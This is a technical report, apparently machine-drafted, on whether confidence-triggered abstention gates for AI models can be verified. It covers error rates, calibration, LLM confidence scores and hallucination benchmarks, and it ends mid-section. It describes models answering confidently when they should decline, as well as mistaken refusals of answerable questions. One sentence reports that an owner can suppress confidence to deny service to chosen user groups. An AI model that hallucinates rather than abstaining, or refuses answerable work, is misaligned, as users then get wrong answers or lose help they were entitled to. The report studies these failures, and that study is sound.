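# Can an Abstention Guarantee Be Verified When the Model's Own Confidence Triggers It?

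## What a confidence-triggered abstention gate is and what it might promise

An abstention gate is a rule that releases an AI model's answer only when a score passes a threshold. Otherwise, the system declines to answer or hands the case to a person. The gate is confidence-triggered when the score comes from the model itself and is meant to indicate how likely the answer is to be right. The model may state or compute this score, or engineers may estimate it from the model's behaviour. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025), a survey of the field, lists medical diagnosis, credit scoring, predictive policing and the screening of job candidates as areas where abstaining can be better than risking a wrong output.

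C. K. Chow wrote about the idea in 1957, in the early years of automatic pattern recognition, and again in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which gives the rule that later work still starts from. Researchers now call it classification with a reject option, selective prediction, or, when a person takes over the withheld cases, learning to defer. One deployed example is Perspective, a Google tool that scores online comments for toxicity. According to Google's *Ask a Techspert*, the company trained Perspective to flag uncertain comments for human review, and moderators who look at those comments first can correct more than 80% of the mistakes. How reassuring that figure is depends on how the gate works and which error rate it refers to.

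### From input to release or fallback

An input $x$ arrives and the model $f$ produces an answer $f(x)$. A confidence function $v_f$ assigns that answer a score between 0 and 1. A selection function $g$ compares the score with a threshold $\tau$, and the system either releases the answer or goes to its fallback. In the notation that Ruggieri and Pugnana use, the whole machine is the pair $(f, g)$:

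$$(f,g)(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } g(x)=1\\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\text{with}\qquad g(x)=1 \text{ exactly when } v_f(x)>\tau.$$

For a classifier that gives each possible class a probability, a common choice of score is the largest of those probabilities. Engineers can set the threshold by running the model on held-out examples. To answer 80% of cases, they set $\tau$ at the 20th percentile of the scores. This method uses only the scores and doesn't need the correct answers, so it controls how often the system answers but not how accurate those answers are. The fallback may be no answer, another model or a human expert, who costs money and also makes mistakes.

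*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tests a gate of this kind on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model that handles images and text. For each question, the model received up to 18 frames from a video and five possible answers. It had to return a choice, a confidence between 0 and 1, a flag for abstaining and the frames that supported the choice. The gate ignored the flag and withheld an answer if the output did not parse, the choice or confidence was missing, or the confidence fell below a threshold. This made abstention "fully controlled and auditable by the system designer". On 300 questions, raising the threshold reduced the share of answers let through from 98.7% to 63.7%, and the share of those that were wrong from 23.6% to 9.4%.

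### Chow's rule

Where should the threshold sit? Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and an abstention costs $c$. If the system answers with the most probable class, its expected cost is the chance that this class is wrong. It should therefore abstain when that chance is $c$ or more. Write $\eta_z(x)$ for the true probability that class $z$ is correct given the input $x$. Chow's rule, in the form that *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives for any number of classes, is then:

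$$\text{abstain if } \max_z \eta_z(x)\le 1-c, \qquad \text{otherwise answer with the most probable class.}$$

With $c = 0.2$, the system answers only when the best class has a true probability above 0.8. More precision above that threshold is unnecessary because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, learning that the probability exceeds 0.88 or 0.96 would not change the decision.

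The same threshold can be written in terms of rewards, as *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) does for scoring language models. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns $-\lambda$, the break-even probability of being right is $\lambda/(\lambda+1)$. When an error loses as much as a right answer gains, the model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. When an error loses four times as much, the threshold rises to 0.8. The threshold depends on somebody's judgement of how bad an error is, so it will differ between medicine and creative writing.

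People who cannot assign a numerical penalty to abstaining can instead seek the highest answer rate that keeps errors under a limit, or the fewest errors at a given answer rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that both goals lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's cost model. The system ranks inputs by their true expected loss, answers below a cut-off, abstains above it, and may choose at random for inputs at the cut-off. The paper also proves that a score can replace the true expected loss, even if its values differ, as long as it ranks inputs in the same order, because the cut-off can be adjusted to match.

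All of this assumes that the gate has the true probabilities, or at least their true order, but in practice it has only an estimate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, which tested its proposals on remote-sensing images, showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain estimation errors. The theorem justifies thresholding $\eta$, but the deployed gate thresholds $v_f$, and Chow's argument gives no reason to think the two agree.

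### Ten thousand cases, two error rates

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, defined the two quantities that most later papers report. One is the share of inputs that the gate lets through, which they call coverage and which will be the answer rate here. The other is the share of wrong answers among those let through: their term is risk, others write selective risk, and accepted error rate is plainer. If $\ell$ equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the cases the system will meet,

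$$\text{answer rate}=\mathbb{E}[g(X)], \qquad \text{accepted error rate}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(X)]}.$$

El-Yaniv and Wiener stress that both are unknown, because they depend on a distribution of cases that nobody knows. A test set gives estimates of them.

The base error rate is the share of answers the model would get wrong if it answered every case. The miss rate is the share of those wrong answers that the gate lets through. Suppose a model faces 10,000 cases and would get 1,000 of them wrong, and its gate abstains on 2,000 cases, including 700 of those 1,000.

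| | Model would be right | Model would be wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate releases the answer | 7,700 | 300 | 8,000 |
| Gate withholds the answer | 1,300 | 700 | 2,000 |
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The base error rate is 10% and the answer rate is 80%. The accepted error rate is 300/8,000, or 3.75%. The miss rate is 300/1,000, or 30%. The last two rates describe the same 300 wrong answers, and a vendor could truthfully advertise either.

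They answer different questions. Someone holding a released answer wants to know how likely it is to be wrong, and 3.75% is the figure for that person, on average over released answers. Someone who asks whether the gate works when it is needed wants the miss rate: of the occasions on which the model was about to be wrong, the gate failed to act on 30%. The four rates hang together by simple arithmetic:

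$$\text{accepted error rate}=\frac{\text{base error rate}\times\text{miss rate}}{\text{answer rate}}, \qquad \frac{0.10\times 0.30}{0.80}=0.0375.$$

A low accepted error rate can therefore come from an easy workload rather than from the gate. If a model errs on 3% of cases and the gate never abstains, the accepted error rate is 3%, which is under a limit of 4% even though the miss rate is 100%. An effective gate can also exceed that limit on a hard workload. If the model would be wrong half the time, a gate that catches 90% of the errors and answers half the cases still has an accepted error rate of 10%.

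The two rates also require different data. To estimate the accepted error rate, a tester only has to label released answers. Estimating the miss rate also requires labeling the answers the model would have given on withheld cases, so the system has to keep them. By a rough calculation from Ortiz's figures, the loose threshold let through about 70 wrong answers and the strict one about 18. The strict threshold therefore still released about a quarter of the errors, even though it cut the accepted error rate by more than half. Google's report that Perspective caught more than 80% of mistakes suggests a miss rate below 20%, but that figure alone doesn't show how often unreviewed comments were misjudged.

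A user would also notice a third number in the table, the 1,300 right answers that the gate withheld. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) observe in *Designing for Doubt* that benchmarks for language models have concentrated on this kind of mistake, refusing requests that were fine. Such benchmarks don't measure how often a model goes ahead when it should have stopped, so a tester could reduce the 1,300 to zero without ever looking at the 300.

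The table shows when abstaining is worthwhile. Answering everything produces 1,000 errors, while the gate produces 300 errors and 2,000 abstentions. If an abstention is $c$ times as bad as an error, the gate is better as long as $c$ is under 0.35, the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener note that a gate that rejects everything makes no errors, so the error rate on accepted answers is nearly meaningless without the answer rate. Ravikumar rescored published results on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, subtracting as much for an error as a right answer adds. All eight models, which date from 2024, scored below a policy of never answering, because even the most accurate of them was right on only 47% of the questions it attempted.

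### Calibration

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, for example, 80% are right. In Ravikumar's comparison, a model that always states 0.95 but is right 70% of the time is overconfident, while a model that always states 0.5 and is right half the time is well calibrated, although less accurate.

Calibration matters to the gate because Chow's threshold is a probability. If answers scored 0.8 are right only 60% of the time, a threshold of 0.8 enforces a different trade-off between errors and abstentions from the one intended. But calibration alone doesn't make a gate useful. Ravikumar's well-calibrated model gives every answer the same score, so any threshold either releases everything or withholds everything. A gate also needs scores that separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*,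 a doctoral thesis on selective prediction, Rabanser (2025) explains why simple recalibration after training cannot fix a poor ranking.

### Three promises

Someone who sells, approves or relies on such a gate may have any of three promises in mind.

The switching promise, (a), is that the gate abstains when the score is low, which involves comparing the score with a threshold and routing the question accordingly. When ordinary code makes the comparison, as in Ortiz's system, an engineer can check it exhaustively. When the threshold is an instruction to the model, the comparison becomes approximate. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers gave a model a threshold in words and compared its decisions with its confidence, measured beforehand. Confidence predicted abstention even after accounting for the threshold and the difficulty of the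 question. But at 80% confidence, the model was as likely to abstain as to answer when the instructed threshold was only about 53.5%, whereas a calibrated model following the instruction would have reached that point at a threshold of 80%. So even the switching promise needs the comparison to happen outside the model.

A gate can also work as promised when the confidence score has been manipulated, because it still correctly abstains when the score is low. Rabanser showed that a model's owner can lower the model's confidence for chosen groups of users, so that they get no service, while keeping overall accuracy high.

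The error-rate promise, (b), is that the accepted error rate stays under a limit on a stated population of cases. Unlike the switching promise, it needs labelled data. In the example, the accepted error rate is 3.75%, so a limit of 4% would hold if the 10,000 cases were the whole population. If they are only a sample, a certificate has to account for sampling error. The promise limits only the average, so it would still hold if all 300 errors fell on one kind of patient or one kind of contract.

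The competence promise, (c), is that the gate abstains whenever the model is not competent. This is what the phrase "the system knows when it doesn't know" suggests to most people. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024) comes close to this promise when it describes abstention as "a direct method for explicitly defining these knowledge limits". These limits are of two kinds, ambiguous cases, which are close to the boundary between two answers, and outliers, which are unlike anything in the training data. Ruggieri and Pugnana class the ordinary confidence threshold as a remedy for ambiguity and describe separate methods for outliers, such as estimating how dense the training data were around an input.

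If "competent" means that the model is right in the case at hand, the gate broke the competence promise 300 times. But it could also mean that the model is usually right on inputs of that kind, and then we can't tell from the table whether the gate kept the promise. Suppose each of the 8,000 released cases belonged to a kind on which the model is right 96.25% of the time. Chow's ideal gate would release all of them at $c = 0.2$, and we would expect 300 errors. The totals would be the same if the 300 errors instead all came from a kind of input on which the model is always wrong and always confident.

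The strict reading can be met in the setting El-Yaniv and Wiener considered, where there is no noise and some rule in a known family labels every case correctly. Their gate keeps every rule that fits the training examples and abstains unless all of those rules agree on the new case. Since the correct rule is among them, a released answer is never wrong. If the family is finite, the gate also answers most cases once it has enough examples. This is not assured for infinite families in general. Even with simple linear classifiers, some data distributions force a gate of this kind to abstain on every case. The best gate in this setting relies on assumptions about the problem rather than a threshold on a confidence score, and nobody can make those assumptions for a language model answering open questions.

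Ortiz's second experiment shows how a gate can keep its error-rate promise without keeping its competence promise. He cut the evidence from 18 frames to 6 on the same questions. The median stated confidence stayed at 0.9, and he concludes that the threshold gives mechanical control that is "not epistemic". The gate still kept the error-rate promise fairly well, because the error rate at the same threshold stayed at about 9% while the answer rate fell from 63.7% to 53.7%. The result counts against the idea that confidence follows the available evidence, but somewhat less than the threefold cut in frames suggests, since a third of the questions were of a type that can be answered from a single frame.

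### The claim that the gate is directly testable

This report examines the claim that a confidence-triggered gate can be tested like any other safety function, meaning an action that brings equipment to a safe state when a specified hazardous condition arises. In its strongest form, the claim is that the threshold, the trigger and the response can all be checked. An auditor can read the threshold in a configuration file and find the score for every case in the log. A tester can feed in a low score and see whether the answer is withheld and the case reaches a person. These checks don't require a theory of what happens inside the model, unlike a check of whether the model is honest or careful.

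A defender can also argue that the gate is testable even though confidence is only an estimate, because engineers already test safety devices that rely on imperfect sensors. A boiler cutout, for example, responds to a thermocouple with a known error. If labelled cases show that low confidence scores go with wrong answers, then confidence is an imperfect sensor too, and the miss rate measures how imperfect it is.

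This argument is right for the switching promise. For the other two, it depends on the comparison with the boiler, where the hazardous condition is excessive temperature and the sensor measures temperature. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose a gate for AI agents that is closer to the boiler's. Their agent pauses when an operation lacks something it requires. If it is told to "give Sarah a bonus", it has no employee identifier, amount or reason, and anyone can verify that those fields are empty. Even so, in a preliminary evaluation over 144 scenarios, this kind of enforcement blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions. With a confidence trigger, the hazardous condition is a wrong answer, and the sensor is an estimate from the same model whose answer is in doubt. A tester can heat a thermocouple or inject a score of 0.1, but can't make a model less competent on demand to see whether its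 score falls. The tester has to find questions that the model gets wrong, and what the test establishes depends on where those questions came from.

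## Where the confidence score comes from and how it relates to competence

Engineers choose a language model's confidence score from several candidates, each of which measures something that correlates with being right. The strength of that correlation varies with the model and the questions. No theory explains why the score should fall when the model is about to be wrong in the way that physics explains why a thermocouple responds to heat.

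### What engineers can measure

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next, and these probabilities are the cheapest source of a score. In one part of his video experiment, Ortiz asked for a single letter from A to E, took the log probability $\ell_i$ of each letter and rescaled the five probabilities to add up to 1:

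$$p_i=\frac{\exp(\ell_i)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\ell_j)}, \qquad \text{score}=\max_i p_i.$$

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) score confidence in short free-text answers by averaging the negative log probability of the answer's tokens, with a lower average indicating higher confidence. The score's weakness is that it depends on wording as well as content. A model can put nearly all its probability on one year and still score as less confident because it splits that probability between "1912" and "in 1912".

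Engineers can also ask the model to state its confidence, which works even when the provider doesn't reveal token probabilities. The model generates this number as text, and models tend to give round figures. In Ortiz's main experiment, the stated confidences were mostly values such as 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0.

Semantic entropy avoids the problem of wording by comparing several answers to the same question. The system samples the model repeatedly, with some randomness, and groups together the answers that mean the same thing. If $q_j$ is the share of samples in group $j$, the simplest version of the score is

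$$H=-\sum_j q_j\log q_j.$$

Ten samples that all name the same city have an entropy of 0, and an even split between two cities has an entropy of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Entropy measures how consistent the answers are, so a model that has thoroughly learned a falsehood will repeat it in all ten samples and get the best possible score of 0.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states, the numbers the network computes between its input and its output. Its training labels determine what it measures. Phillips and colleagues compare two probes. The first learns to predict whether semantic entropy would be high, which avoids the computation of sampling but misses whatever sampling misses. The second learns from graded answers to predict whether the model will be right. It is the only score discussed so far that is fitted to correctness, so it needs labelled examples.

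The score can also come from a different model. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) have a language model split a scientific claim into conditions and mark the critical ones. A second model, trained on general text to judge whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, compares each condition with the available evidence. Each condition's margin is its strongest support minus its strongest contradiction, and the score is the largest absolute margin among the critical conditions. Withholding low-scoring verdicts substantially reduced errors on two scientific benchmarks.

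This design partly addresses the objection that the sensor and the thing it monitors are the same model. But the checker is also a learned model, and the formula uses the clearest condition rather than the weakest, so a claim with one well-documented condition and one doubtful one still gets a high score.

### The rank condition

A gate uses only the order of the scores. If an engineer cubes every score and the threshold, the gate releases the same answers as before, even though a score of 0.9 becomes 0.73 and scores that were calibrated no longer are. Calibration still matters when the threshold is set by weighing wrong answers against abstentions, as in Chow's rule, but checking calibration is a separate problem from checking the order.

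What has to be true of the order for a stricter threshold to reduce errors? Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, gives the exact condition. Write $e(t)$ for the accepted error rate at threshold $t$. When someone raises the threshold from $a$ to $b$, the gate stops releasing the answers with scores from $a$ up to, but not including, $b$. Write $m(a,b)$ for the error rate among those answers. In terms of errors, the theorem says that raising the threshold never increases the accepted error rate if and only if

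$$m(a,b)\ \ge\ e(b)\qquad\text{for all } a<b.$$

In other words, the answers the gate newly withholds must be wrong at least as often as those it still releases.

The proof takes a line of algebra. The answers released at $a$ are a mixture of those still released at $b$ and those in the band between. If $w$ is the answer rate at $b$ divided by the answer rate at $a$, then

$$e(a)=w\,e(b)+(1-w)\,m(a,b), \qquad\text{so}\qquad e(a)-e(b)=(1-w)\,\bigl(m(a,b)-e(b)\bigr).$$

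Since $1-w$ is never negative, the error rate cannot rise as long as the bracketed term isn't negative. If the condition fails for some pair $a$ and $b$, moving the threshold between those two values raises the error rate. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, 35% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 3.75% of the released ones, so that gate easily meets the condition.

A simpler condition, stronger than necessary, is that the model is at least as likely to be right on any input as on any lower-scoring one. This implies the band condition, because every answer above $b$ is then at least as reliable as every answer below it. The band condition doesn't imply this one in return. Doku's counterexample involves only inputs that have zero probability of occurring, but ordinary counterexamples are easy to build. Take three equally common kinds of question with scores of 0.5, 0.7 and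 0.9, and error rates of 10%, 12% and 2%. As the threshold rises, the error rate on accepted questions falls from 8% to 7% to 2%, even though the gate rejects the first kind of question before the second, on which the model is worse. So a steadily falling error curve, the usual evidence that a gate works, doesn't rule out that the gate ranks a whole kind of question wrongly.

The condition also doesn't determine how much a gate will help. Doku tested it on 10,000 hospital stays from the MIMIC-IV database, using software that assigned each stay to one of twelve care pathways. Accuracy rose through five bands of confidence, from 23% in the lowest to 94% in the highest, with no reversals. But the software was right only 35% of the time overall, and the gate had to withhold 97% of cases to reach 93% accuracy, which made it close to useless.

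The same paper includes a case where the ordering fails. A system trained on early film ratings was tested on predicting later ones. Its confidence score was the number of ratings recorded for the user or for the film, whichever was smaller. Withholding the least confident 10% of predictions lowered the root-mean-square error from 1.027 to 1.021 stars, but withholding 25% raised it to 1.035, which is worse than withholding none.

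Doku's hypothesis is that the count measures how much history the system has, while the later errors came from changes over time. When the system had to predict for users it had never seen, withholding by the film's count helped at every step. On the later ratings, disagreement among five copies of the model trained from different random starts was a better score than the count. Withholding 25% of predictions by this score cut the error from 1.024 to 1.001, with one tiny reversal on the way. These differences are small, but they show that whether the error falls steadily as more predictions are withheld depends on the score as well as the data. An engineer who finds a reversal may be able to fix it by choosing a different score.

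### Confidently wrong answers

A common measure of ordering is the AUROC. Here it is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect order gets 1. Phillips and colleagues measured it for four small models on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
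| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

No score wins everywhere, so evidence that a score works on one model is weak evidence about the next.

AUROC averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, so it can be fairly high even when the most confident answers are poorly ranked. This matters for a strict gate because it releases only those answers. For Qwen, a large group of answers had a semantic entropy of almost exactly 0, and the group included both right and wrong answers. A threshold cannot separate answers that share the same score. If 8% of that group were wrong, for instance, the gate could not get its error rate much below 8% without declining everything.

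Phillips and colleagues found such a floor with Ministral on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. With entropy-based scores, no gate that let the model answer a useful share of questions got its error rate down to 15%. When they tuned a threshold on held-out questions to meet a strict target, the error rate on new questions was well above it. Combining entropy with the correctness probe lowered the floor and brought the results closer to the targets. The combination works because the two signals overlap only moderately, with rank correlations of 0.34 to 0.54 on TriviaQA. Adding the probe did not reliably help semantic entropy meet its targets on the hardest benchmark, a set of medical questions, where the probe itself was harder to calibrate. All the models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters and all the answers were short, so the size of the effect in the largest current models is unknown.

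### Why models answer when they should decline

Part of the explanation may lie in how developers grade models. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang argue this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and in their April 2026 *Nature* paper, "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations". Scoring by accuracy alone sets the penalty for an error to zero, so the break-even probability is also zero, and a guess with even a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) make the same argument in *AA-Omniscience* and add that such benchmarks reinforce overconfidence in the later stages of training.

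The incentive to guess affects some gates more than others. It acts on the decision to answer, and a model that has learned to guess may still give its guesses low probabilities. An external threshold can catch those guesses, but a system that leaves the decision to the model lacks that protection. Stated confidence is probably more vulnerable to the incentive than these probabilities are, because it is part of the text that training shapes. Still, the argument about grading isn't enough to conclude that the scores become worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

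Anthropic found in 2025 that a signal for familiar names inside a model can switch off the model's default refusal to answer. A familiar name doesn't guarantee that the model can answer the question correctly, so a question about an obscure detail of a famous person's life could switch off the refusal without the model having the answer. Familiarity would be a plausible confidence score because it usually accompanies knowledge, but it would fail on such questions.

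Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the point just before a model writes its first token. They sorted the vocabulary into a set $A$ of tokens that begin phrases such as "insufficient evidence" and a set $C$ of all the others. If $z_t(x)$ is the raw score, or logit, that the model gives token $t$ for input $x$, the margin between answering and abstaining is

$$\Delta(x)=\max_{t\in C} z_t(x)-\max_{t\in A} z_t(x).$$

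A positive margin means the model is about to answer, and its sign matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases. The tests covered ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The unanswerable questions had no definite answer, came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, or lacked a document needed to work out the answer.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81. But it was positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. An outside gate could use the same margin with a threshold stricter than zero, but it would also block more questions the models could have answered, and they already declined 32% of those.

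To find the parts of the network responsible, Nguyen and colleagues added an adjustable scaling factor to every attention head and MLP sublayer. They set these factors to sharpen the distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions, then pushed them all up and, separately, all down. They identified the important components as those whose factors resisted the push, typically about 5% of the total. Components that favour answering tend to sit in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining mostly act near the end and often fail to outweigh them. Amplifying the answer-favouring components tenfold almost eliminated mistaken refusals, but even when the abstention-favouring ones were amplified a thousandfold, the model still answered many unanswerable questions.

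Removing the answer-favouring components mostly turned refusals into answers, which fits this account less well, because removing them should have made the model more cautious. Nguyen and colleagues take this to mean that those components also represent whether a question is answerable, so "answer-favouring" describes them only loosely.

A small network trained on the outputs of these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own margin, and reduced mistaken refusals from 32% to 13%. The models therefore contained better information about when to abstain than their outputs showed, which is a good argument for probes. But the study left out wrong answers to answerable questions, so a score built this way could be excellent at detecting false premises and still be useless for telling whether the model has the date of a treaty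 right.

### Eighteen frames and six

Withholding evidence is about as close as a tester can come to lowering a model's competence on demand, which makes Ortiz's cut in video frames worth a closer look. A third of his 300 questions asked why or how something happened, a third asked about the order of events, and a third asked for descriptions that a single frame might settle. The full set of frames had 12 spread evenly over the video and 6 from its middle third, while the sparse set had 6 evenly spaced ones. With the gate on stated confidence, the results were:

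| Threshold | Answer rate, 18 frames | Accepted error rate, 18 frames | Answer rate, 6 frames | Accepted error rate, 6 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 23.6% | 97.3% | 27.4% |
| 0.625 | 87.7% | 17.9% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| 0.71 | 63.7% | 9.4% | 53.7% | 9.3% |

In the original condition, each stricter setting of the gate gives fewer errors, as the rank condition requires. The curve moves in steps because the scores cluster at round numbers, although Ortiz calls it smooth. Raising the threshold from 0.71 to 0.83 withholds only two more answers, because hardly any scores lie between those values. Raising it further to 0.92 cuts the released answers from 189 to 52, one of which was wrong. An engineer who wanted the model to answer 40% of questions would have to choose at random among the answers scored 0.9.

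On average, the model's stated confidence followed its competence rather well when two-thirds of the frames were removed. Accuracy without a gate fell from 76.4% to 72.6%, so a calibrated score should have dropped by about four points. Mean confidence dropped by about three, from 0.832 to 0.804, although the median stayed at 0.9. Ortiz instead compares the drop in confidence with the share of frames lost. That is the wrong standard for testing whether confidence follows competence, because six frames were often enough, as he partly concedes when he notes that videos can be repetitive.

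His example of overconfidence has a similar problem. When asked how a brown dog keeps a white dog down, the model answered correctly with full confidence from 18 frames, but wrongly with a confidence of 0.70 from 6. That confidence is too high for a wrong answer, but a gate set at 0.71 would have withheld it.

The evidence against token probabilities is stronger. When the prompt asked for a single letter, accuracy was 82.4% with 18 frames. It fell to 77.3% with six frames from the first half of the video and 78.7% with six from the second half. The mean probability of the chosen letter was 0.871 with 18 frames, 0.861 with the first half and 0.872 with the second. Accuracy therefore fell by up to 5.1 percentage points, while the mean probability changed by at most 0.01. If the only problem were how the model puts its confidence into words, the token probabilities should have done better than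 the stated numbers.

The steady error rate of about 9% at the 0.71 threshold also conceals two changes that happened to cancel. Ortiz's breakdown by type of question implies the following counts:

| Type of question | Released, 18 frames | Wrong, 18 frames | Released, 6 frames | Wrong, 6 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why or how | 57 | 3 | 40 | 1 |
| Order of events | 53 | 9 | 40 | 3 |
| Description | 81 | 6 | 81 | 11 |

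On questions about causes and order, the gate withheld more answers and released fewer errors. On descriptive questions, it released just as many answers as before, but nearly twice as many were wrong. That difference is only five answers, so it could be partly luck. Still, descriptive questions were supposed to need the fewest frames, and a system that handled mainly such questions would have had very different results from what the average suggests.

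### How often current models decline

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found with their benchmark, AbstentionBench, that "Reasoning LLMs fail on unanswerable questions". Nguyen and colleagues draw the same conclusion from that benchmark and two related evaluations. Even leading models did not reliably abstain when a question was about an unknown future, rested on a false premise, or left out essential information, and neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably fixed this.

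AA-Omniscience tests a different failure, in which the question has an answer and the model may not know it. Jackson and colleagues built the original version from 6,000 hard factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. The models have no search or other tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if confident, since declining is better than being wrong. A separate model then grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The benchmark's hallucination rate is

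$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{declined}}.$$

The hallucination rate can be lower than the miss rate because its denominator includes every question the model declined, even those it would have got right. Jackson and colleagues describe it much like a miss rate, as the likelihood of a wrong answer when the model doesn't know the right one. In the example of 10,000 cases, the gate let through 300 wrong answers and withheld 2,000 answers, so the hallucination rate would be 300/2,300, or 13%, while the miss rate was 30%. The two are equal only if every declined question would have produced a wrong answer and no answer was partly right. Otherwise the hallucination rate is lower, so a buyer can treat it as a minimum for the miss rate.

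The hallucination rate can also differ sharply from the accepted error rate. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting was right on 39% of questions and had a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku was right on 16% and had a rate of 26%. By a rough calculation from those figures, more than half of the answers each model gave were wrong, even though Haiku declined to answer far more often.

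Models have improved a great deal since then. The benchmark's net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, and the best model in the 2025 paper scored 4.8. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the leaderboard for a version launched in October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. Setting partly right answers aside, these published scores imply roughly the following:

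| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined | 37% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Accepted error rate | 7% | 24% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but when it doesn't produce the right answer, it usually gives a wrong one instead of declining, even though its instructions favour declining. Accuracy and the ability to decline appropriately are evidently separate, and a buyer who looks only at accuracy would pick the model with over three times the accepted error rate.

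A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard is 4%, from Gemini 4 Argon. Since Argon is not among the top three on net score, it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, so it declined about half of them. In an older edition of the leaderboard, the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters.

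The grading has started to change as well. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in the company's overall index and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. With those weights, one more guess by a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results is worthwhile only if its chance of being right is above about 58%, whereas any chance above zero would be enough if only accuracy counted.

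These results describe models that decide for themselves whether to answer. They don't show how well an outside gate would perform using the same models' confidence scores, because the benchmark records no scores. They also don't show the miss rate, because nobody made the models answer the questions they declined.

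## Whether a model's calibration can be verified

An operator can apply Chow's rule to a confidence score only if the score is calibrated, and no test can establish calibration in general. However many labelled answers a tester collects, some badly miscalibrated score would produce data that look the same as data from a calibrated score. The tester can still check narrower claims, including the one that matters most for a gate with a fixed threshold.

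### Expected calibration error

Let $S$ be the score of an answer, and let $R$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The calibration curve $\rho(s)$ is the true share of right answers among those scored exactly $s$. A perfectly calibrated score has $\rho(s)=s$ everywhere. The usual measure of departure from this is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which is the average gap:

$$\text{ECE}=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\rho(S)-S\bigr|.$$

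The difficulty is estimating $\rho$. To find $\rho(0.8137)$ directly, a tester would need many answers with that exact score, but a continuous score almost never takes the same value twice, as Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues (2024) point out in *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time*. If the tester instead treats each answer as its own group, an answer scored 0.8 is off by 0.2 if it is right and by 0.8 if it is wrong, so a perfectly calibrated model with all its scores near 0.8 would appear to have an ECE of about 0.32 instead of 0.

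Testers therefore sort the answers into bins, often 15 of equal width. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ answers, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{ECE}}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{share right in } b-\text{mean score in } b\bigr|.$$

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers have confidence scores between 0.8 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.85, and 160 of them are correct. Accuracy in this bin is 0.80, so the gap is 0.05. The bin holds a fifth of the answers, so it adds 0.01 to the expected calibration error.

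This estimate can be wrong in either direction. Overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out, which makes it too low. Chance makes it too high, because even a perfectly calibrated model's bins will be slightly off, and the absolute values of those errors can't cancel. In *T-Cal*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023) built a statistical test that corrects for chance and ran it on image classifiers. For two of their three image collections, they recalibrated each classifier on 2,000 images and tested it on 8,000 others. One version of a network called MobileNet-v2 failed with an estimated ECE of 1.69%, while another version passed with 1.76%. The reversals were larger between different networks. A ResNet 50 from one of these collections failed at 0.62%, and a ResNet 56 from the other passed at 1.84%. When a buyer compares two vendors, a difference of this size may be due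 to chance.

### A curve that oscillates too fast

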